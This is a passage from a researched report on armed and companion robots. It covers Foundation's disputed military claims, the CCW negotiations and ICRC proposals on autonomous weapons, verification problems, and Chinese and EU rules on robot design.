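A promise can also spread a norm among engineers and the public. A former employee told Focal News that at least two employees left the American start-up Foundation after it turned to military work (*SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026). Duncan reports that a leading robotics expert resigned from OpenAI amid the dispute over military AI. Public pressure can work faster. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots kill in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

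### When someone else will sell the robot

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, never signed the letter, and arms manufacturers have mounted guns on its machines. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said the company sold only to the United States and allied governments but would not dictate how they used the robots. An article on cur.at that quotes him concludes that the letter may have closed one route to armed robots but done little to slow their spread. Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) reports that by 1 December 2022 a Chinese company had built a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

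A promise not to sell armed robots achieves less when other suppliers can easily expand production. Suppose an army wants 1,000 armed robots and planned to buy 600 from companies that then promise not to sell any, and 400 from other suppliers. If the other suppliers can make 600 more, the army still gets all 1,000, perhaps later or at a higher price. If they can make only 200 more, it gets 600 in total. Few companies could build a good legged robot in 2022, so refusals then may have caused some delay. Dozens of firms now make humanoids and robot dogs, so the delay is probably shorter.

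The buyer can also punish a company that refuses. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude to power fully autonomous weapons. Officials demanded freedom to use it for "any lawful purpose" and labelled the company a risk to national security, Duncan reports. Other leading AI companies kept working with the military, though OpenAI said it had secured its own protections against such use. A robot maker that depends on government orders would have reason to be more careful about refusing.

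### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation started in San Francisco in 2024 and first offered its humanoid, the Phantom, for factories and warehouses. It moved towards defence during 2025. The president's son Eric Trump is an investor and its chief strategy adviser. The company describes itself as the only one in the United States and Europe explicitly building humanoids for defence (Marcus, *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars*).

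Much of what Foundation has said about its military work is disputed. Its best-known claim is that it has $24 million in US military contracts, which Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported as a recent deal with the Pentagon. When Will Knight of WIRED asked for details, the company listed five contracts. It had inherited two by buying a smaller firm, Boardwalk Robotics, and the other three came through the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research nonprofit in Florida.

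Focal News reports that federal spending records contain no $24 million contract with Foundation, and four contracts with Boardwalk worth $3.22 million in total. TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* reports that IHMC won a Navy contract in 2025 for about €21.5 million, close to $24 million at the article's exchange rate. The $24 million figure may therefore be mostly IHMC's award. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels*, Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc claimed more than $70 million in military contracts, far more than appears in the records Focal News describes.

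The company also said that it sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. Thubron reports in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* that the company called this the first deployment of a humanoid in a combat theatre, and that its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, claimed the robots proved they could pick up supplies. But Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, says the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, told reporters that no demonstration took place. LeBlanc then wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

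Focal News and TecnoAndroid give such similar accounts of this episode that they probably rely on the same investigation, so they count as one source. LeBlanc's retreat makes their account more believable. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on the project, according to Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії*.

Two other deals have not gone beyond talks. Foundation says it is negotiating with Israel's military over as many as 1,000 robots for the tunnels under Gaza, but it has announced no purchase. It has also pitched the Phantom for patrols on the Mexican border. *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no pilots or active prime contracts with the company.

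The MK-1 is far from able to do a soldier's job. Thubron reports that it carries about 20 kilograms, isn't waterproof and lacks the battery life for wide use. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* puts its maximum load at 40 kilograms. Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на фронта. Възможно ли е и кога?*, summarising a BBC visit, says it can't get up after a fall. In a promotional video from May 2026, a person hands the robot a mortar round, which it slowly lowers. When visitors came in July, it failed to finish the loading task in 15 minutes.

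Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a laundry-robot company, watched the video and said that an automatic turret would do the job without a humanoid. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, likewise expects cost to favour simpler wheeled machines on the battlefield. If they are right, armed robots may not come mainly from general-purpose ones, and a promise about general-purpose robots would not cover many of the weapons that armies buy.

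Foundation's statements about weapons have changed with the audience. Pathak told Marcus that nobody had asked for an armed Phantom but that he would build one if the US military did. He told WIRED that the company was exploring weapons and might unveil something within a couple of months. In a July 2026 interview with Euronews, summarised in Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom*, he said the company would begin testing armed robots in 2027. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Eric Trump-partnered robotics CEO addresses 'Terminator' fears* that by November LeBlanc was describing the next model, the MK2, as ready to engage enemies with machine guns.

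Less than two weeks later, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reported that production of the MK2 would start in early 2027 and that the company's defence work was still in logistics. The MK2 is meant to resist rain and dust and carry 91 kilograms.

Foundation may fail before it arms its robots. It had deployed only about ten when Pathak spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, though it had earlier aimed to build 10,000 by the end of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* reports that the company missed its payroll on 30 October. Still, its failure would not show that the industry's promise had held. Investors were discussing a valuation of about $3 billion for a company whose main distinction was its willingness to break that promise, and a better-run competitor could also offer to arm its robots.

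Roboticists disagree about when the technology will be good enough. Rodney Brooks told WIRED that humanoids would need more than a decade to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. Another roboticist, who spoke anonymously, thought that a robot able to go through a door first was nearly feasible. General AI models have improved so quickly at controlling robots in 2026 that it seems unwise to plan on having a decade.

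### The case for arming them

Defenders of military robots make a moral argument as well as a commercial one. LeBlanc, who served with the Marines in Iraq and Afghanistan, thinks we have a moral obligation to send robots to war in place of soldiers. In tportal's *Ne umaraju se i ne osjećaju strah*, a summary of a *Time* article, he argues that robots don't tire or feel fear, can work amid radiation or chemical weapons, and would not commit the crimes that soldiers commit under stress. He also thinks large robot armies on both sides could deter war, as nuclear weapons do.

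Pathak mainly argues that humanoid robots would make attacks more precise. An army that now bombs a building to kill one person inside could send in humanoids to find that person and spare everyone else. He adds that China and Russia will not hold back, so American restraint would only leave the United States weaker.

The argument that robots save soldiers' lives is strong for dangerous jobs that don't involve shooting. An unarmed robot can carry ammunition, search for traps and map a building before anyone enters, and none of this would break the 2022 promise. Arming the robot helps further only if somebody has to fight inside the building.

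Whether armed robots' precision saves bystanders depends on what the army would have done without them. Suppose a robot raid kills one bystander and a bomb kills four. Robots then save bystanders only if the army launches fewer than four raids for each bomb it would have dropped. Critics expect more attacks, because a government that risks no soldiers faces less opposition at home. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch also warns that robots could speed up fighting and give civilians less time to escape, and that weapons technology tends to become cheap and spread, as drones did.

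Foundation says that a person would keep the final decision to use force. But Pathak told Duncan that he would reduce human involvement when speed mattered, for example when a robot had less than a minute to save lives. Losing contact with the operator also creates pressure to let the robot decide. Some drones in Ukraine already find and attack targets by themselves when Russian jamming cuts off their operators, and an armed humanoid could lose its connection in a tunnel.

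Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, replies that modern militaries already rely on highly automated weapons, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles. He argues that a commander who decides to use such a weapon remains responsible, even though the last human decision comes earlier than with a manually fired one. That argument works well for a gun aimed at missiles over the sea, but it is less convincing for a robot that must tell a fighter from a frightened resident several minutes after the commander's decision.

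### From promise to law

The six companies also asked for a law, which can bind companies that never made such a promise. In 2023 Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots with mounted weapons. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported it. The bill would also ban using robots to threaten or harass people, and would generally require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property.

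The legislature did not pass the bill in the 2023–24 session. Supporters filed it again for 2025–26, and it will lapse if it is still pending when that session closes in January 2027. North Dakota addressed a smaller part of the problem in 2025, when it extended its stalking and harassment laws to cover people who use robots to stalk or harass.

The Massachusetts bill would have the most effect on people like those in the 2022 videos, who bought a robot and added a gun. It could also stop a local company from selling armed robots to private customers. But it exempts the US military and its contractors, so it would not affect a company like Foundation if the Pentagon ordered armed humanoids.

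The US Senate Armed Services Committee has rejected the strictest limits that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed for autonomous weapons. The defence bill it approved would require the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. Pathak's point about China and Russia would apply even to a strict American law, which is why campaigners want a treaty.

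## Can states agree to rule out a kind of robot?

Campaigners have sought a treaty mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

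A protocol on autonomous weapons would define them by what they do, not by their shape. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the members' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself, even if a person decided beforehand what kind of target it should look for. Drones are the best-known candidates, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds tanks, submarines and air defences. An armed humanoid could also meet the definition.

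### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members put lethal autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013, held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, and then created the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2018, campaigners counted 26 countries in favour of a complete ban. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* reports that Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia led the opposition to formal negotiations that year.

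Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the members' five-yearly review conference in 2021 again failed to open treaty negotiations and gave the experts no concrete goal. But the debate had moved on from a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) said in its closing statement that most states were ready to give up autonomous weapons with unacceptable risks and to limit the others.

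In 2023 the members asked the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The experts' report contains an agreed definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, and a statement that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine.

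The experts reached consensus partly by cutting provisions from the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil and the ICRC regretted losing a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, and several countries regretted losing earlier demands that weapons be reliable and their actions traceable. Головне в Україні reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

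### The conference of November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating a treaty, which they wanted finished within a year. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch made the same demand jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots.

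Support for the proposal falls as the commitment becomes more specific. In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, 163 states voted in October for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but just over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

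The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and to the presence of observers such as the European Union. Delegates had to cancel formal sessions and talk informally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree a whole treaty in 15 months. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians were stalling deliberately, whereas the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept.

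Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Press accounts disagree about France and Germany. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the *Guardian*, lists both as opponents of a binding law. Stanciuc, who relays Politico, reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany wanted an "international instrument". Politico's version fits better with France's statement in September that it was willing to accept a mandate for negotiations. China was more open than the other large military powers, and the *Guardian* lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one.

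The members reached a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, after the conference was due to end. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The final text uses "elaborate" instead. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters had softened their position in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

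Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. The experts now have something definite to produce and a deadline, which they lacked after 2021. However, the experts and then the convention's members would each have to approve the instrument by consensus, so Russia can block it at least twice more.

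### A rule in two parts

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The clearest version of this proposal is in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, weapons triggered by a person's presence, and weapons that search for targets matching a description of a person.

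All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. The ICRC would let them attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An army may lawfully attack the bus while the soldiers are aboard, but a machine that has classified it as a target might strike after they have left and the bus is carrying passengers again. The experts' draft of December 2025 also called for limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, and for a way to switch the weapon off.

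Applied to some existing and possible weapons, the ICRC's rule gives these results:

| Weapon | What selects the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | The gun's computer | Legal within limits |
| Drone that follows a tank chosen by its operator | The operator | Probably not an autonomous weapon |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | The drone | Legal within limits, if its effects are predictable |
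| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | The drone | Prohibited |
| Humanoid whose gun an operator aims and fires | The operator | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Humanoid that looks for fighters in a tunnel | The humanoid | Prohibited |

The three drones could be the same machine with different software. On some drones, AI controls the final approach, which Playtech's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa* calls a "last-mile" capability. A person has still selected the target if the drone only keeps following the vehicle that its operator picked, but if the drone loses that vehicle and chooses another, the drone has selected the target.

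The limits on area matter because even accurate software is often wrong about what it picks out when other vehicles far outnumber real targets. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a district with 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it would pick out about 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles. If its commander confined it to a stretch of the front with 10 tanks and 50 other vehicles, it would pick out about one wrong vehicle for every 20 tanks.

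Small drones would be a hard case for the ICRC's proposed rule that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature. Soldiers drop grenades from quadcopters that hobbyists also buy, so these drones are arguably military only by use. On a strict reading, the rule would stop an automatic gun from shooting one down, even though doing so might protect everyone beneath it. Negotiators would probably need an exception for defence against drones.

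For armed general-purpose robots, the ban on targeting people is the most important part of the rule, because a humanoid's main military advantage is that it can enter buildings and tunnels where people are. In August the ICRC asked for this ban to be added to the experts' text, but in September it still described it as an outstanding issue.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new limits. It accepts that people must keep control, but wants each state to decide how. The United States wants more time to work out how the existing rules apply and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said countries face different security situations. These governments also have military reasons to avoid limits. The Pentagon,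 for example, set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. But they don't specify how long a drone may search for targets or how large an area it may cover, and Austria fears that each country will answer such questions differently. As Brazil pointed out, the ban on unpredictable effects that the experts dropped largely restated existing law. Governments that think existing law is enough therefore had little reason to object to it.

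Russia also argues that autonomy can reduce the harm from war, which is plausible for some weapons. A drone that reliably recognises a tank may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage aimed at the same tank. But the ICRC's rule would allow that drone, so the argument counts against the rule only if autonomous weapons also spare civilians when they target people. This is much harder, because the machine would have to recognise a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law forbids attacking. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

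There is little public evidence to test either claim. Anews notes that available information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. This uncertainty also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. If it kills a family, the commander can blame the software, and the manufacturer can blame how the army used it. The experts' report affirms that responsibility stays with people, but without records of what the weapon detected and why it fired, investigators may be unable to tell who was at fault.

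Campaigners and the UN human rights office also warn that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals. A treaty would not bind those groups directly. It could reduce how many of these weapons they can steal or buy from armies, but it would do little to stop a group from adding software to commercial drones. The ICRC also worries that police would adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

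### The precedent of blinding lasers

States have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons once to prohibit a weapon before armies used it widely. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others had campaigned for a ban for several years. The Pentagon changed its policy to support a ban in September 1995, and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser as the protocol was being adopted.

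Armies gave up very little under the ban. It prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind, so armies could keep lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure eyes. Armies also had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Once the United States had changed its mind, no major power was determined to prevent agreement.

None of this is true of autonomous weapons in general. Armies already use some of them, partly to get around jamming. A prohibited weapon may have the same body, camera and explosive as a permitted one, so there is no clear line between them. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules.

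A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the 1995 protocol. Armies could keep their missile defences and tank-hunting drones, and the ban would draw on a similar revulsion. But armies would give up more than they did in 1995, since much of war is fighting people on foot.

The convention's recent record is also poor. The *Guardian* reports that it has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol, but the protocol deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions left after a war.

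### Could anyone check?

The blinding-laser protocol has largely held without inspectors, probably because armies had little reason to break it. An agreement on autonomous weapons would need more checking. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval. As with civilian robots, the software could also change after the inspection.

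Some violations would still leave evidence. Suppose ten operators each need at least two minutes to examine a target before approving an attack. Together they can approve no more than 300 attacks an hour. If their drones carry out 1,000 in an hour, most cannot have had a proper human check. A drone that keeps finding and attacking moving targets while its radio link is jammed is probably choosing them itself. Engineers could also test a captured weapon to see whether it reacts to human figures. None of these methods would catch an army that keeps a prohibited mode in reserve for a major war.

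Tamper-resistant records of each attack would help more, and investigators could request them after a suspicious incident. The experts' earlier drafts moved toward this by requiring that a weapon's actions be traceable. Without that requirement, states would mostly have to trust one another's internal investigations. The December 2025 draft called for governments to investigate and report incidents themselves and did not provide for outside inspectors.

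Even a treaty with weak verification would give officers and engineers grounds to refuse illegal work, and it could stop open sales of prohibited weapons. But a government that expects its enemy to cheat will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could decide a battle.

### A treaty without the holdouts

The convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any member can propose a protocol in writing. If a majority of members agree, currently at least 65, the UN has to convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, but some of them may not want to defy Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so an opponent could attend the conference and try to block the result.

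Supporters could instead use the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. States took a similar route with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, when the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Willing countries could also negotiate independently, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

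Many governments doubt that this would achieve much. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing these weapons stayed out. South Korea, India and South Africa warned against splitting the talks between several forums. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, supports their doubts, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

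The landmine ban is a more encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most countries stopped making and trading the mines, and for many years even some non-members used fewer. Still, a ban can weaken when members feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the danger from Russia. Countries near Russia would face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons, and sooner if Russia had never accepted it.

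A treaty among willing states would therefore do little to restrain the armies that are developing these weapons fastest, but it could still shrink the market. If it banned transfers as well as use, manufacturers in member countries could not export weapons that hunt people, and companies elsewhere would lose those countries as customers. This would matter more for armed humanoids, which no army is known to use in combat yet, than for the drones already used in Ukraine.

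## What do laws and standards require of robot designers?

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most robots, because most of them do civilian work. Their designers are subject to national law and technical standards. The penalties for breaking these rules range from none to having a product taken off the market.

### China

On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), the guidelines bar developers of robots built for emotional interaction or long-term companionship from optimising for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. Developers must also assess how hard it would be for a user to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship.

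To train a companion robot, a developer has to score its behaviour. If the score rises with every minute the owner keeps talking, training will favour whatever prolongs the conversation, such as sounding hurt when the owner says goodnight. The guidelines rule out that kind of score. They don't restrict affection itself, and a developer who rewarded "satisfaction" instead might still produce a robot that lonely people can't stop using.

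The guidelines apply to robots that perceive, decide and act in unstructured or changing surroundings, so they don't cover a scripted welding arm. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that robots must carry a visible sign that they are robots, and that if a robot keeps learning after release, its developer must set points at which a person confirms its decisions. Developers must also reassess the risks after a major update or a change of use, and should not exaggerate their results.

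These guidelines are almost certainly advisory. The same ministry issued guidelines on brain–computer interfaces in February 2024, prepared by the same ethics subcommittee, and in its notice offered them to researchers "for reference".

In March 2026 the industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued separate trial measures that make ethics review compulsory for AI projects that may threaten human dignity, health or public order. A company or university doing such work must set up an ethics committee or, if it can't, hire an outside review centre. The reviewers normally decide within 30 days, check approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end a project. Offenders face penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research. The review criteria are broad, so a committee judging a companion robot may well turn to the more specific November guidelines,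 which would give them some practical force even though they are advisory.

In China, some projects need a second ethics review by government-convened experts. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the list of these projects, and two of its three entries could cover robots. One covers systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and the other covers highly autonomous decision-making where someone could get hurt. But a project can skip the second review if it already goes through a government registration or approval that checks ethics, as some generative AI services do. A companion robot that talks through a registered chat service might therefore avoid the second review.

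China also has binding rules on AI services that imitate people, in force since 15 July 2026. *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that they forbid content that fosters emotional dependence or manipulates users into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. According to Eastern Eye (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. These removals are the best evidence from China that a rule about attachment can change a product. However, the rules were written with software in mind and contain little about robots that can also touch their owners.

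The humanoid ethics standard that China's industry ministry proposed on 2 December would require a one-touch switch for a robot's emotional mode and users' active confirmation of intimate physical contact, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). Robots would have to indicate that they are robots the whole time they are on. Makers would have to encrypt biometric data, irreversibly erase all data when a robot is scrapped, and give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter.

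None of this is in force, and the ministry has not published a draft. As unwire.hk reports, the proposals are a plan to start a project, with comments open for one week, although Eastern Eye calls them "draft standards". ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafters will have 18 months. The standard is one of nine in a package that also covers electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers and record-keeping. If the ministry approves the plan promptly and the drafters keep to schedule, they will finish in mid-2028. At the pace officials expect for 2026, Chinese factories would make about 150,000 humanoids by then.

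Once finished, the standard would have far more force than the guidelines, because Chinese law forbids anyone to make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard. Much would then depend on its wording. For instance, the drafters will have to decide how a robot keeps indicating what it is. A small light is easy to overlook, but an hourly spoken reminder could distress someone with dementia who had been enjoying the robot's company.

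Two older Chinese documents have less force. In February 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry released a "standards system" for humanoids and embodied AI. It imposes no duties on designers. CCTV News describes it as a six-part framework, ranging from shared terminology to safety and ethics, under which the committee and its partners will write the standards. RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft guideline in August set a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028.

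The other document is a set of governance guidelines for humanoid robots that a legal forum released at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2024. Article 30 makes the guidelines voluntary, even for those who sign them. The guidelines call for developers to include a way to interrupt a robot when its user can't control it. They also mention emotional dependence, but treat it as a matter of user education. By 2026 both ministries had shifted responsibility for it to the designer.

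| Chinese document | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand on designers |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai humanoid guidelines, 2024 | Voluntary | A way to interrupt a robot that its user can't control |
| Standards system, February 2026 | Framework for future standards | None directly |
| AI ethics review measures, March 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis | Review before and during risky projects |
| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Binding, on an interim basis | No content that fosters emotional dependence |
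| Research ethics guidelines, November 2026 | Advisory | No optimising for use time or attachment |
| Humanoid ethics standard, December 2026 | Proposed, with no draft published | Consent to intimate contact; a switch for the emotional mode |

### The European Union

The European Parliament passed a resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123, asking the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics. It wanted an EU agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance. It suggested that the most autonomous robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" that could themselves owe damages. Under a code annexed to the resolution, designers were to include kill switches and make sure that people could recognise a robot as a robot, and users were not to turn robots into weapons.

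The resolution was not binding, because Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose a law. Electronic personhood attracted the most attention and opposition. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, partly because makers could have used it to escape responsibility for their products. The Commission never proposed it, and Parliament rejected the idea in 2020. The EU has no agency or register for robots.

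Other parts of the resolution appear in more general laws. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers goods that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

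The main law on physical safety is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines in general and has no chapter on humanoids. A maker must keep a self-directing machine within its defined task and movement space, protect the controls against tampering, and reduce the psychological stress of working beside the machine. Where appropriate, the machine must also communicate its planned actions in a way people can understand. These rules would cover a robot that startles people, but they don't address the risk of people growing too fond of one.

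Before the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act lists product laws in two groups, and products covered by the second group are exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moved machinery into the second group and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

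*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what the Commission must carry over, including the technical requirements for high-risk AI and the duties to manage quality, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. On paper, robot makers no longer face a second procedure but keep the same obligations. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that the change came at short notice and was long contentious. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes.

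The deadline for the Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements falls about 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. The regulation's existing safety rules apply during that period, but there are no harmonised standards yet to show makers how to meet them with AI. Harmonised standards are officially recognised by the EU, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply, so companies treat them as nearly compulsory. In the meantime, makers may rely on recognised standards under the AI Act where those cover the same issues.

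### How a home robot would reach the European market

Suppose a company wants to start selling a humanoid in the EU in spring 2027. The robot tidies rooms, loads the dishwasher and chats with its owner.

The company would have to establish that its product legally counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which are covered by electrical and radio law instead. A cautious company would assume that the regulation applies to a humanoid that does housework, although someone could argue that it is a household appliance too. Excluding it would be odd because it could fall on a child, and the EU has previously recognised a standard for personal-care robots under its machinery rules.

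The manufacturer would then list the hazards, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a child hanging on the robot's arm or someone asking it to carry boiling soup. The regulation requires the designer to remove a danger if possible, then protect people against what remains, and only then rely on warnings. For example, a sticker that reads "keep children away" isn't enough if softer joints would solve the problem.

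For most machines, the company checks its own work, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU rules. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must examine that part. The phrase could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include models that learned before sale and no longer change, which would cover far more robots.

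This gives designers a reason to keep learned models out of the safety functions. A company could let a large model plan the housework while a simple, separate program enforces speed limits near people, a design many safety researchers also recommend. However, deciding not to mix bleach with ammonia isn't a safety function in the usual engineering sense, so the model that makes that decision could end up in a kitchen without anyone outside the company examining it.

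The AI Act would probably still cover the robot's conversation, because the amendment didn't move chat systems that perform no safety function. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A robot foundation model that both handles conversation and detects people would be harder to assign to one law or the other.

After a robot is sold, national authorities can test it and order a recall. The company doesn't have to reassess the robot for an update it planned for in its original assessment. But if an update creates a hazard that the company didn't foresee in that assessment, whoever installs the update may have to take on a manufacturer's duties and assess the robot again. An update that adds a new skill, such as frying food, could well create such a hazard.

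### A speed limit for a robot arm

Laws like these leave numerical limits to technical standards. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, got a new edition in 2025, 14 years after the previous one. It now includes the limits from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document, on how hard a robot may press on or bump into each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot pins someone and 280 newtons for a brief bump from which the person can recoil.

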